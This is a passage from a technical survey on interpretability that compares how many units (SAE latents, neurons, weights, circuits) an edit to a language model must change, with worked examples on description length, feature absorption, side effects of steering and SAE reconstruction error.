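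Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging SAEs by *description length*, the number of bits needed to communicate an activation to someone who has the dictionary. If L₀ latents are active out of D, and recording each strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary can reduce L₀, but identifying each latent then takes more bits. Replacing L₀ with k gives a similar description length for an edit. With B = 7, the one-latent edit above takes 7 + 24 = 31 bits. The three-neuron edit takes 21 + 24.4 = 45.4 bits because it specifies three strengths instead of one. This is about 1.5 times as many bits as the one-latent edit, rather than three times as many.

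For layer 8 of GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing the activation at one token:

- An SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits.
- Sending all 768 neuron values needs 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.
- A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens has only one active latent, but naming it takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. With the strength, the total is about 2,006 bits.

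Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last case, which comes from multiplying the 7 and the 1,999 instead of adding them as their formula requires. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because it loses some of the activation and the other two lose none. Unlike description length, L₀ alone would have put the enormous dictionary first.

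The number of bits needed to name each unit does not explain the advantage that Marks and colleagues found for latents. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents for vectors of 512 coordinates, so naming a latent takes 15 bits and naming a neuron takes 9. Naming 100 latents therefore takes 1,500 bits, while naming 1,500 neurons takes 13,500. Accounting for the dictionary's size reduces the advantage from 15-fold to 9-fold, so the neurons' position in the model and the method of ranking them mattered much more.

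The formula also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. Spread over a million tokens, this adds 134 bits per token, but for a single edit it would make up most of the total description length. Short descriptions can also be unintelligible, so Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations.

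In a test on images of handwritten digits that compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, like the hypothetical dictionary with one entry for every complete combination of names. On this small problem, choosing an SAE by description length favored reusable parts, which choosing by sparsity alone would not have done.

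### Splitting

The same preference for sparsity can divide a concept among several latents, which is called *feature splitting*. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate it with two properties, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. Another has one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The second dictionary always has fewer active latents on average, because it uses one latent instead of two when both properties are present.

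Splitting latents for A and B into three (A alone, B alone, and both together) can lengthen or shorten the description, the number of bits needed to record which latents are active. If A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs, splitting lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If they usually occur together, say on 9% of inputs, the combination is common enough to justify its own latent, because splitting lowers the average number of active latents to 0.11 and the description length to 0.60 bits.

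Feature splitting can raise or lower the number of latents an edit has to change. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for property A and another for property B, while a split dictionary has latents for A alone, B alone, and both together. Removing both properties from an input that has them takes one change in the split dictionary and two in the unsplit one. But removing A from every input with a fixed set of latents takes two changes in the split dictionary, to the latents for A alone and for both, and only one in the unsplit dictionary. Counting changes per prompt can therefore favour the split dictionary, while counting them for the concept as a whole favours the unsplit one.

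In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case of splitting in Gemma-2-2B, using a task in which the model names a word's first letter. One SAE had separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and words beginning with uppercase "L". A classifier using both latents detected the letter noticeably better than one using only the best single latent. Editing the general concept "begins with L" would require changing both.

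### Absorption

Splitting is easy to notice if the latents have clear labels. Chanin and colleagues also describe a problem that is harder to notice, *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead.

One latent seemed to detect words beginning with "S" but did not activate on "short", where a separate latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "begins with S" direction as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly on that word, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablating it after removing its "begins with S" component had no significant effect.

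Sparsity explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short". Since "short" always begins with "S", the SAE can learn

latent 1: direction s, active on words with "S" except "short"

latent 2: direction s + t, active on "short"

With absorption, an SAE needs one latent for "short" instead of two, with no loss in reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case of this kind, and confirmed this by training SAEs on artificial data with known features.

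How absorption affects the unit count depends on the type of edit. To make a word look as if it begins with "S", a researcher can add latent 1's direction, so the count is 1. Removing the letter from "short" is harder. Ablating latent 1 does nothing, because it is already at zero, and ablating latent 2 removes the rest of the word as well. A single change works only if the experimenter may give latent 1 a negative strength, which the SAE itself never produces:

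(s + t) − s = t

To remove the concept from all words, a researcher would have to find and ablate every latent that has absorbed it, which would also damage other information about those words. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may therefore take many more latents than people expect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. These dictionaries also tend to have few active latents on any one prompt, so a low count on single prompts can coincide with poor coverage of the concept. The problem may not affect all learned features equally, since Shabalin and Piotrowski report that splitting and absorption did not appear in their transcoders by default.

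## Off-target effects

Many of the experiments so far set no limit on side effects or checked for only a few kinds of damage. Without a limit, an edit can get the lowest possible count by breaking the model.

### One weight in seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in the second matrix of an early Llama-7B MLP to zero. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model's top prediction was "cold", with a probability of 81.4%. After the edit, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

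If the units are weights, this edit has a count of 1 and changes the answer, but it also severely damages the model's general performance. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When Yu and colleagues kept this weight and zeroed 7,000 other very large ones, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. The weight produces a huge activation in one coordinate that persists through the later layers. Restoring that activation brought accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight must matter in other ways too.

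Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that the earlier study had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose about 4,400-fold, yet accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Relying on that test to check for side effects would have badly underestimated the damage.

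Training only the largest weights in OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on a science test from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLPs' second matrices instead raised it to 64%. The weights a model depends on most can therefore be a poor choice for changing its behaviour.

Measuring economy only by the number of units changed can favour the wrong representation. Suppose a researcher wants a model to reply in French without getting worse at arithmetic, where it normally answers 80% of questions correctly. Under representation A, changing one unit makes 90% of replies French but cuts arithmetic accuracy to 40%. Under representation B, changing six units makes just as many replies French and cuts accuracy only to 78%. If the researcher accepts a loss of at most five percentage points, only B's edit is acceptable, even though it changes six times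 as many units.

### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures the target effect and one kind of side effect. It covers five types of entity, such as cities and verbs, and each type has several attributes. The 3,552 cities, for instance, have a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. The task is to change one attribute without changing the others.

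*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a city" and saves the activation at "Tokyo". They then patch only the units for country into the activation at "Paris" in other prompts. Huang and colleagues call this kind of patch an *interchange intervention*. The model should now answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but still answer "French" when asked which language people in Paris speak.

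Let A be the attribute to change, E the original entity (Paris) and E′ the other one (Tokyo). The two scores are

Cause = share of questions about A for which the answer becomes the value for E′

Isolation = average, over all the other attributes, of the share of questions for which the answer is still the value for E

and the overall score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B by editing the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The table shows each method's overall score at its best layer, as a percentage. "Neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream.

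| Units patched | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from adversarial erasure | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons, trained for Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, trained for Cause and Isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS directions, trained for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS directions, trained for Cause and Isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

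The questions kept for the test were mostly ones that the model already answered correctly, so leaving the activation alone would give an Isolation score near 100% and a Cause score near 0%, or about 50% overall. The SAE latents scored slightly less than that. An average near 50% could come from an edit that does nothing or from one that changes half of the answers it should change and half of those it shouldn't, so the two scores need to be reported separately.

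The comparison also puts the SAE at a disadvantage. A classifier selected the SAE's latents by how well they predicted an attribute, whereas the best method trained its directions on the two effects being scored. The SAE edit also lost any part of the activation that the dictionary didn't reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues address the selection problem by training a mask to choose the latents.

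When Huang and colleagues increased the share of available dimensions that each method patched from about 1% to about half, Cause generally rose and Isolation fell. The best method needed only about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 of 4,096. Patching few units can therefore help limit side effects, provided they are the right units.

However, sparser dictionaries do not seem to help. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token tended to do better on RAVEL than SAEs with the usual 20 to 200. They suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. They also point out that steering a few important latents can change an answer even when the concept is spread over many. Some of their other tests therefore set latents to zero, which removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it.

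### Side effects that should happen

Some changes that RAVEL counts as side effects follow logically from the edit. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, in another time zone, and at a different latitude and longitude. Suppose an edit always changes the country and these four facts, but leaves the language as French. Only one of the five other attributes is unchanged, so Isolation is 20% and the overall score is 60%. This consistent edit scores only ten points more than making no edit.

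Some attributes may be so closely linked in the model that no edit can separate them. A DAS subspace trained to change a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Also training the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged largely removed this effect, but none of the five supervised methods cleanly separated country from language, or latitude from longitude. Moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as its language is therefore one of the hardest cases in the benchmark. Language and continent were easier to separate.

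Evaluations of weight edits often apply the opposite rule. He and colleagues counted a ROME edit as a failure if the model did not use the new fact to answer two-step questions. Either rule can be right, depending on the purpose of the edit. If the purpose is to test whether the model has a separate variable for a city's country, the continent should stay the same, at least at the point of the edit, whereas correcting an outdated fact should change its consequences too.

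A researcher can avoid most of this confusion by sorting behaviours before the experiment into those that should change, those that should stay the same and those that may do either. The last group is needed because the right answer is sometimes unclear. For example, if an edit moves Paris to Japan, people there might or might not still speak French. Changes in that group are worth reporting, but they shouldn't count for or against the edit.

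Sorting the consequences of an edit does not show how they came about. An edit aimed at the country may also change a separate variable for the continent, or later layers may compute the new continent from the new country. The model gives the same answers in both cases, but only the first is a fault in the choice of units. Checking whether the continent direction has already changed at the edited layer would help distinguish the two cases.

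### Steering one feature and measuring the rest

Steering can also impair abilities unrelated to the steered concept. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and political views, one at a time, using steering factors from −20 to 20. It tested the model on general knowledge, medical questions, social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration. Accuracy on the knowledge test changed little for any of the latents between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

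Staying within the range did not prevent side effects. Raising a latent for gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the latent does not necessarily respond to text about age. A latent for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for immigration changed them by 3.9%. Each of these edits has a unit count of 1, and a test of general knowledge would not have detected the side effects.

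Anthropic suggests that the model may represent some of these concepts as correlated. A small preliminary comparison is consistent with this, since prompting the model on abortion and immigration had side effects comparable to those of steering. If the concepts are correlated, some off-target effects come from how the model links the topics and would appear under any method of control. Some off-target effects were also desirable. For example, a latent for considering multiple perspectives lowered all nine types of bias score without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

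Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader survey in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision or thoroughness, using differences in average activations. They first found the range of steering strengths that kept the text from degenerating. Another model then scored the outputs from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, including the one they were steering.

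Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. This difference rules out the possibility that any intervention of this kind disturbs the model equally.

A single pattern, in which the model becomes either more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. The effects are also often lopsided. Steering towards thoroughness made a model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Researchers therefore cannot reliably predict side effects from the similarity between two steering directions, which is the same whichever one they apply. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

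### Which behaviours to test

No list of tests can cover everything a model does. Ong and colleagues note that researchers usually check a few hand-picked measures. For example, the neighbourhood scores for weight edits cover only subjects similar to the edited one. If the same people choose the edit and the tests, they may leave out the behaviours most likely to suffer.

Choosing the test behaviours at random would help, but the tests can still miss side effects. If an edit affects 5% of all behaviours, a random sample of 60 will include none of the affected ones about 5% of the time. In practice, nobody has a complete list of behaviours to sample from.

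General measures such as perplexity on ordinary text avoid the need to choose which behaviours to test, and they would have revealed the super weight's effect immediately. But a severe change in one rare behaviour barely affects the average.

Another approach is to look for side effects inside the model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steers with one SAE latent and watches a fixed panel of latents in a later layer. The main measure is

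collateral per effect = average number of panel latents that change by more than 0.05 / average size of the change in the output logits

If steering with one latent disturbs 30 panel latents and changes the logits by 10, the latent scores 3. If steering with another disturbs only 12 but changes the logits by 2, that latent scores 6, because it causes more disturbance per unit of change in the logits. The measure needs no list of behaviours, but its denominator includes every change in the logits, wanted or not, so an edit that disrupts the whole output can get a misleadingly good score. The score also depends on the later dictionary and is a poor guide to which disturbances a user would notice.

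Duan also predicted these effects from properties of a latent that researchers can measure without steering. On new text, the latents predicted to be clean were more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2 small, but Duan confirmed only one of these two improvements in the three other models. Such predictions could help researchers decide which latents to test first, though they can't replace the tests.

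### Circuits that every task needs

Damage to other tasks is also a problem for circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

For each task, they ranked the units by attribution score on each of 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consists of the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of those prompts. They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and from neurons inside the MLPs, computing attribution scores with integrated gradients and with RelP. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

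Removing many parts of a model will do some harm whichever parts they are. As a control, Li and Subramani therefore removed a random set of units from outside the circuit, with the same number of units of each type. They calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

specificity gap = fall in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average fall from removing the other tasks' circuits

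A circuit can pass the necessity test but fail the specificity test. Suppose a model scores 100% on a task, and its score falls to 85% without the random set, to 30% without the task's own circuit, and to 31% on average without another task's circuit. Necessity is (0.85 − 0.30)/1 = 0.55, so the circuit clearly matters. But the specificity gap is only one percentage point, because removing another task's circuit lowers the score almost as much on average.

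Something close to this happened with components. In the table, *reuse* is the share of a single prompt's set that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

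Component circuits were similar across prompts, but also across tasks. In one Llama model, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Setting units to their average instead of zero gave similar results. Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may work this way, with general-purpose parts serving many tasks. The shared circuits would then be worth studying, but removing one would still be a poor way to change a single behaviour.

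Neuron circuits were far more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit. The generous cutoff may partly explain this low share, since 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and many of those probably matter little. But reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every cutoff tested. A per-prompt count can therefore understate how many different neurons a task uses, the same problem that Chen and colleagues found with reworded facts. Editing studies can have the reverse problem, since Ernst and colleagues found that some neurons recurred in most of their concept edits.

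The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap (shared units divided by all distinct units) of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The component circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56. Reporting a circuit's size without naming the method therefore leaves out much of what determined which units are in it.

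Li and Subramani repeated the tests with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. The specificity gap was 28.3% of original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons, while the average circuit had 226 latents or 2,242 neurons. The selection rule contributes to this apparent tenfold advantage for latents, because they kept 10% of all neurons for each prompt but only 10% of the latents that had a nonzero score. They did not look for the fewest neurons that would have the same effect.

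Removing even the more specific circuits considerably reduced accuracy on other tasks. For addition, the colour task and the two sets of science questions, removing another task's neurons or latents still reduced accuracy by 26% to 31% of its original value.

Indirect object identification was a different kind of exception. Removing the 256 latents common to its prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top latents greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt. The units that recur across a task's prompts may therefore not include those responsible for the part of the computation a researcher wants to change.

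### Reporting the trade-off

A fair report should give the count, the target effect and the side effects together. Shi and colleagues argue similarly that a target score at one steering strength does not settle the trade-off. They describe a study of medical recordings that comes close to a full comparison. The researchers in that study set a growing fraction of a dictionary's latents to their average values for another group of recordings, and measured the target concept and other concepts at each step.

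For a language model, the researcher can fix the tests in advance and then search for the best set of one unit, two units and so on. For each set, they vary the strength of the intervention and measure the target effect and the side effects on new prompts. They can then discard any setting that is worse than another on both measures. For each number of units, the remaining settings form a curve of side effects against target effect.

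The table continues the invented example of replies in French. For each representation, it gives the highest share of French replies possible without losing more than a given amount of arithmetic accuracy.

| Representation | Units changed | Loss of at most 2 points | At most 10 points | At most 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 35% | 90% |
| A | 6 | 15% | 45% | 95% |
| B | 1 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
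| B | 6 | 90% | 92% | 93% |

If the goal is 80% French replies, A needs one unit when a loss of 40 points is acceptable, but even six units are not enough when the limit is 10 points. B reaches the goal with six units at every limit shown. A single count would not show how the result depends on the limit. Neither would a combined score, such as the harmonic mean in AxBench, because different combinations of success and damage can give the same score.

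The curves also need a control. For each count, the researcher can edit the same number of random units of the same type and scale the edit to the same magnitude. Without that scaling, the random edit might look harmless only because it is small. A curve for prompting is useful too, because it shows how much of the damage comes with the behaviour even when nothing is edited.

When an intervention is tested for several kinds of side effect, the average loss can hide a large loss on one test. If one of 50 tests falls by 50 points and the rest stay the same, the average loss is one point, which would be within most limits. Reporting the largest loss next to the average makes such a failure visible, and the tests with the largest losses are the ones to repeat on new prompts.

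## What the dictionary leaves out

An edit to SAE latents can damage a model even if the researcher picked the right latents, because a dictionary never describes the whole activation. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error:

x = x̂ + e

The error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, which left up to 35% in the error. Because a list of all the neurons leaves no such error, only the SAE's unit count depends partly on how the experimenter handles e.

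### Dropping or keeping the error

Suppose new latent strengths move the reconstruction by Δ. The researcher can pass either of two vectors to the later layers:

error dropped: x′ = x̂ + Δ

error kept: x′ = x̂ + Δ + e = x + Δ

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes dropping the error as common practice, but avoids doing so because that could add reconstruction error to the edited state. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) keeps the error, following the convention of SAE-Lens, a software library for SAEs.

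The toy SAE from the background section shows the difference. In that example, x = (3, 2, 3, 0), x̂ = (3, 1, 3, 1) and e = (0, 1, 0, −1). Suppose the model's score for some answer is x₁ + x₂ − x₄, and the researcher ablates latent 2, which gives Δ = (−1, 1, −1, 1).

| | Latent 2 unchanged | Latent 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Error kept | (3, 2, 3, 0), score 5 | (2, 3, 2, 1), score 4 |
| Error dropped | (3, 1, 3, 1), score 3 | (2, 2, 2, 2), score 2 |

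Latent 2 is worth one point. But a researcher who edits it, drops the error and compares the result with the original model sees the score fall by three points, two of which come from dropping the error. If the goal was a score of 3 or less, the edit seems to succeed with a unit count of 1, but dropping the error alone achieves the goal with a count of 0.

Comparing the edited and unedited reconstructions gives the right answer here, a fall from 3 to 2, but only because the score is linear. If the later layers responded only to the amount by which the score exceeds 3, their response would be 2 for the original activation, 1 after the ablation with the error kept, and 0 for both reconstructions. Dropping the error would then hide the latent's effect completely. Keeping it could lead a researcher to credit latent 2 alone with an effect that also depends on the error, since latent 2 affects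 the response only while the error keeps the score above 3.

Makelov and colleagues got worse results when they searched for latents to exchange using reconstructions instead of the actual activations. Keeping the reconstruction error seems the better default, but the edit then doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary. The other latents cancel out of a steering edit, so a dictionary containing only the steered latent would give the same result with the same edit count.

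In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that other methods had edited to stop drawing a concept, such as a cat. They added directions built from a few dozen of the dictionary's latents, kept the dictionary's reconstruction error, and measured how often the concept came back. In the one case where they varied the dictionary's quality, the recovery rate stayed the same when the explained variance fell from 78% to 47%. Success with the error kept is therefore evidence about the directions used in the edit, but little evidence of how well the dictionary describes the whole state.

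### When the error holds the old value

The kept error may also work against the edit. Suppose a score is +5 when the model is about to answer "Mary" and −5 when it is about to answer "Mike", and the dictionary captures a fraction r of this score on both prompts. Patching every latent from the Mike prompt into the Mary prompt gives

−5r + 5(1 − r) = 5(1 − 2r)

The first term comes from the new latents and the second from the old error. The answer changes only if r is above one half. At r = 0.4 the score stops at +1, however many latents the researcher patches. The minimum KL divergence in Cunningham and colleagues' patching curves was a limit of this kind.

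A researcher could still switch the answer by pushing the latents more than 1.5 times as far from zero as they are on the Mike prompt. This would increase the edit magnitude but not the count. Some procedures also limit such compensation. For example, *The Anatomy of Alignment* sets negative latent strengths to zero, so an edit cannot push a latent below zero to cancel what remains in the error.

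Makelov and colleagues tested whether the error contains task information by replacing activations in the indirect object circuit with their average plus the error. If the error contains none, the logit difference should fall as far as it does with the average alone. For example, if the logit difference were 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average, and 1.8 with the average plus the error, the error would preserve half of the performance that would otherwise be lost. SAEs trained on the task did well on this test, but general-purpose SAEs did not. Task information left in the error may be one reason the general-purpose SAEs needed edits of 32 or more latents.

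*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that information about a concept was still recoverable after ablating the latents that a benchmark had selected for that concept.

### What the error contains

Early evidence suggested that it matters whether researchers keep the error. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised a model's prediction loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, as recounted in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). Gurnee called such errors pathological.

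Follow-up studies found that the gap disappeared when the baseline was instead a move along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. This is probably because most random directions barely affect the model, while real activations differ along directions that it uses. If so, SAE errors do more damage than their length would suggest, but no more than moves along the differences between real activations.

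Engels and colleagues then tested how much of the error e they could predict by fitting a linear map to it from the activation x, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. One would expect this if the dictionary lacks latents for some features, because the contribution of those features stays in the error and a linear map can predict it from x.

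The rest, called nonlinear error, seems harder to remove. In the middle layers studied, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, while the linear part shrank. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were slightly less interpretable than those from the linear part. A more powerful encoder barely reduced the nonlinear error. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that don't yet have a latent than the linear part does.

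Adding either part of the reconstruction error back to the reconstruction reduced the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A larger dictionary may therefore reduce the error without ever making it safe to ignore.

An SAE's reconstruction error also depends on the text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unusual inputs, such as text full of typos, activate more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors. So an SAE's average error on web text can be a poor estimate of its error on the prompts in an editing experiment.

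### Errors as nodes in a circuit

Marks and colleagues include the SAE error in their circuits of latents. At each token and each place with an SAE, they treat the whole error vector e as one node, which they score and select the same way as a latent.

They acknowledge that error nodes are too coarse for a fair comparison with neurons, so they also measured circuits without them. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the models and lowered the maximum faithfulness circuits could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. But ablating a few latents eliminated the models' performance even with every error node in place, so the errors were important to the task but not sufficient for it.

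A unit count is hard to interpret when a circuit includes error nodes. In Pythia-70M, one error node in the residual stream holds 512 numbers. If two nodes in a circuit of 100 were such errors, counting their coordinates separately would give 98 + 2 × 512 = 1,122 units, not far from the 1,500 neurons that explained half of the model's performance. That overcorrects, since a neuron circuit counts only the coordinates it keeps, but counting each error as one unit can be far more misleading. If a useless dictionary always gave the average activation as its reconstruction, everything specific to the prompt would be in the error. A single error node could then carry the whole answer, giving the dictionary a count of 1.

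Arora and colleagues also allowed error nodes in their latent circuits, so this ambiguity affects their counts for latents but not those for neurons.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from the AI Safety Camp research programme, examines what these nodes do in verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Setting the last token's residual-stream error nodes to their averages, in all but the last two layers, cut faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, with those errors still ablated, raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

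Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through those latents. The errors might contain intermediate steps in computing them, which is the researchers' main hypothesis, or ordinary features that the earlier SAEs missed. Removing the errors might also just give the later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. But patching in errors from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors do seem to carry information about the prompt. A small edit to the latents in layers 18 and 19 could therefore be effective even though how the model computes those latents remains largely unexplained.

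### How sparsity changes the count

A sparser dictionary tends to leave a larger residual error. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists residuals for dictionaries of 8,192 latents on captioned images. For the text activations of a small Gemma 3 model, the residual was 0.277 with 32 active latents, 0.234 with 64 and 0.201 with 128. The residual also fell as the number of active latents rose for every other model listed.

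A sparser dictionary can therefore need fewer latents for a small change but be unable to produce a large one. In the Mary and Mike example, suppose a sparse dictionary captures 40% of the score in one latent, and a denser dictionary captures 90% in three latents of 30% each. Patching the sparse dictionary's latent moves the score from +5 to +1. Patching the denser dictionary's latents one at a time moves it to +2, then −1, then −4. Reaching a score of +1 or less takes one latent in the sparse dictionary and two in the denser one. Changing the answer also takes two latents in the denser dictionary, but the sparse dictionary cannot do it.

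Too much sparsity can also make the latents themselves wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. One test used five features, with an average of two present at a time, and one feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. When the researchers started from this correct solution and allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the feature they tended to occur with. If features tended not to occur together, the latents took on negative components instead.

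Latents mix features because mixing reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have strength 1 when present. They occur together on 80% of inputs, and B occurs alone on the rest. If only one latent can be active at a time, correct latents leave a squared error of 1 whenever both features are present, or 0.8 on average. A single latent pointing halfway between A and B reconstructs the pair perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 when B is alone, or 0.1 on average.

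The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time. With only five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers who chose between them by reconstruction error at that sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Mixed latents can keep the unit count low but cause side effects. If the latent for feature 1 has the direction f₁ + 0.3f₀, adding it with strength 10 also adds feature 0 with strength 3. Cancelling this side effect takes a second change, so an edit that affects only feature 1 has a count of 2.

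Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing, such as many latents whose directions overlap with arbitrary activations. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, these signs increased sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also worked best when the SAE had about 200 active latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The best number probably differs from latent to latent. In tests with artificial features, too many active latents also caused mixing, although more of the features survived than with too few.

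Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, which measured how differently each latent behaves on texts with different labels. In Gemma-2-2B, sparser SAEs usually separated the labels better, but on one set of film reviews the separation score fell by 18% when the number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55. Sparsity also usually reduced performance on the classification tasks. The separation score may favour sparse SAEs, because it gives the maximum score to any latent that is active for only one label, and a rarely active latent can meet this condition by chance.

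### What to report beside the count

The most direct check is to patch the latents and the error separately. These are the scores for the two dictionaries in the Mary and Mike example:

| Latents from | Error from | Sparse dictionary | Denser dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | +5 | +5 |
| Mike | Mary | +1 | −4 |
| Mary | Mike | −1 | +4 |
| Mike | Mike | −5 | −5 |

With the sparse dictionary, patching the error alone changes the answer, while patching all the latents does not. The reverse is true with the denser dictionary. The second row also shows the limit of edits that use only the latents' normal values on the other prompt, and therefore which targets those edits can't reach.

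Beside k, a researcher should therefore report:

- whether the edit kept or dropped the error;
- the model's behaviour with the reconstruction inserted and no latent changed;
- the result of patching all the latents, and of patching only the error;
- the average number of active latents and the size of the error, both on the prompts used for the edits;
- the number of error nodes, separately from the number of latents, if the units form a circuit.

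Researchers should report directly how much inserting the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions. They often give the share of prediction loss "recovered" relative to ablating the activation, which can make serious damage look small. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 after ablation, the share recovered is (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2) = 95%, even though the model's perplexity has risen by about 65% (with loss in natural-log units).

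## Tests with random dictionaries and known features

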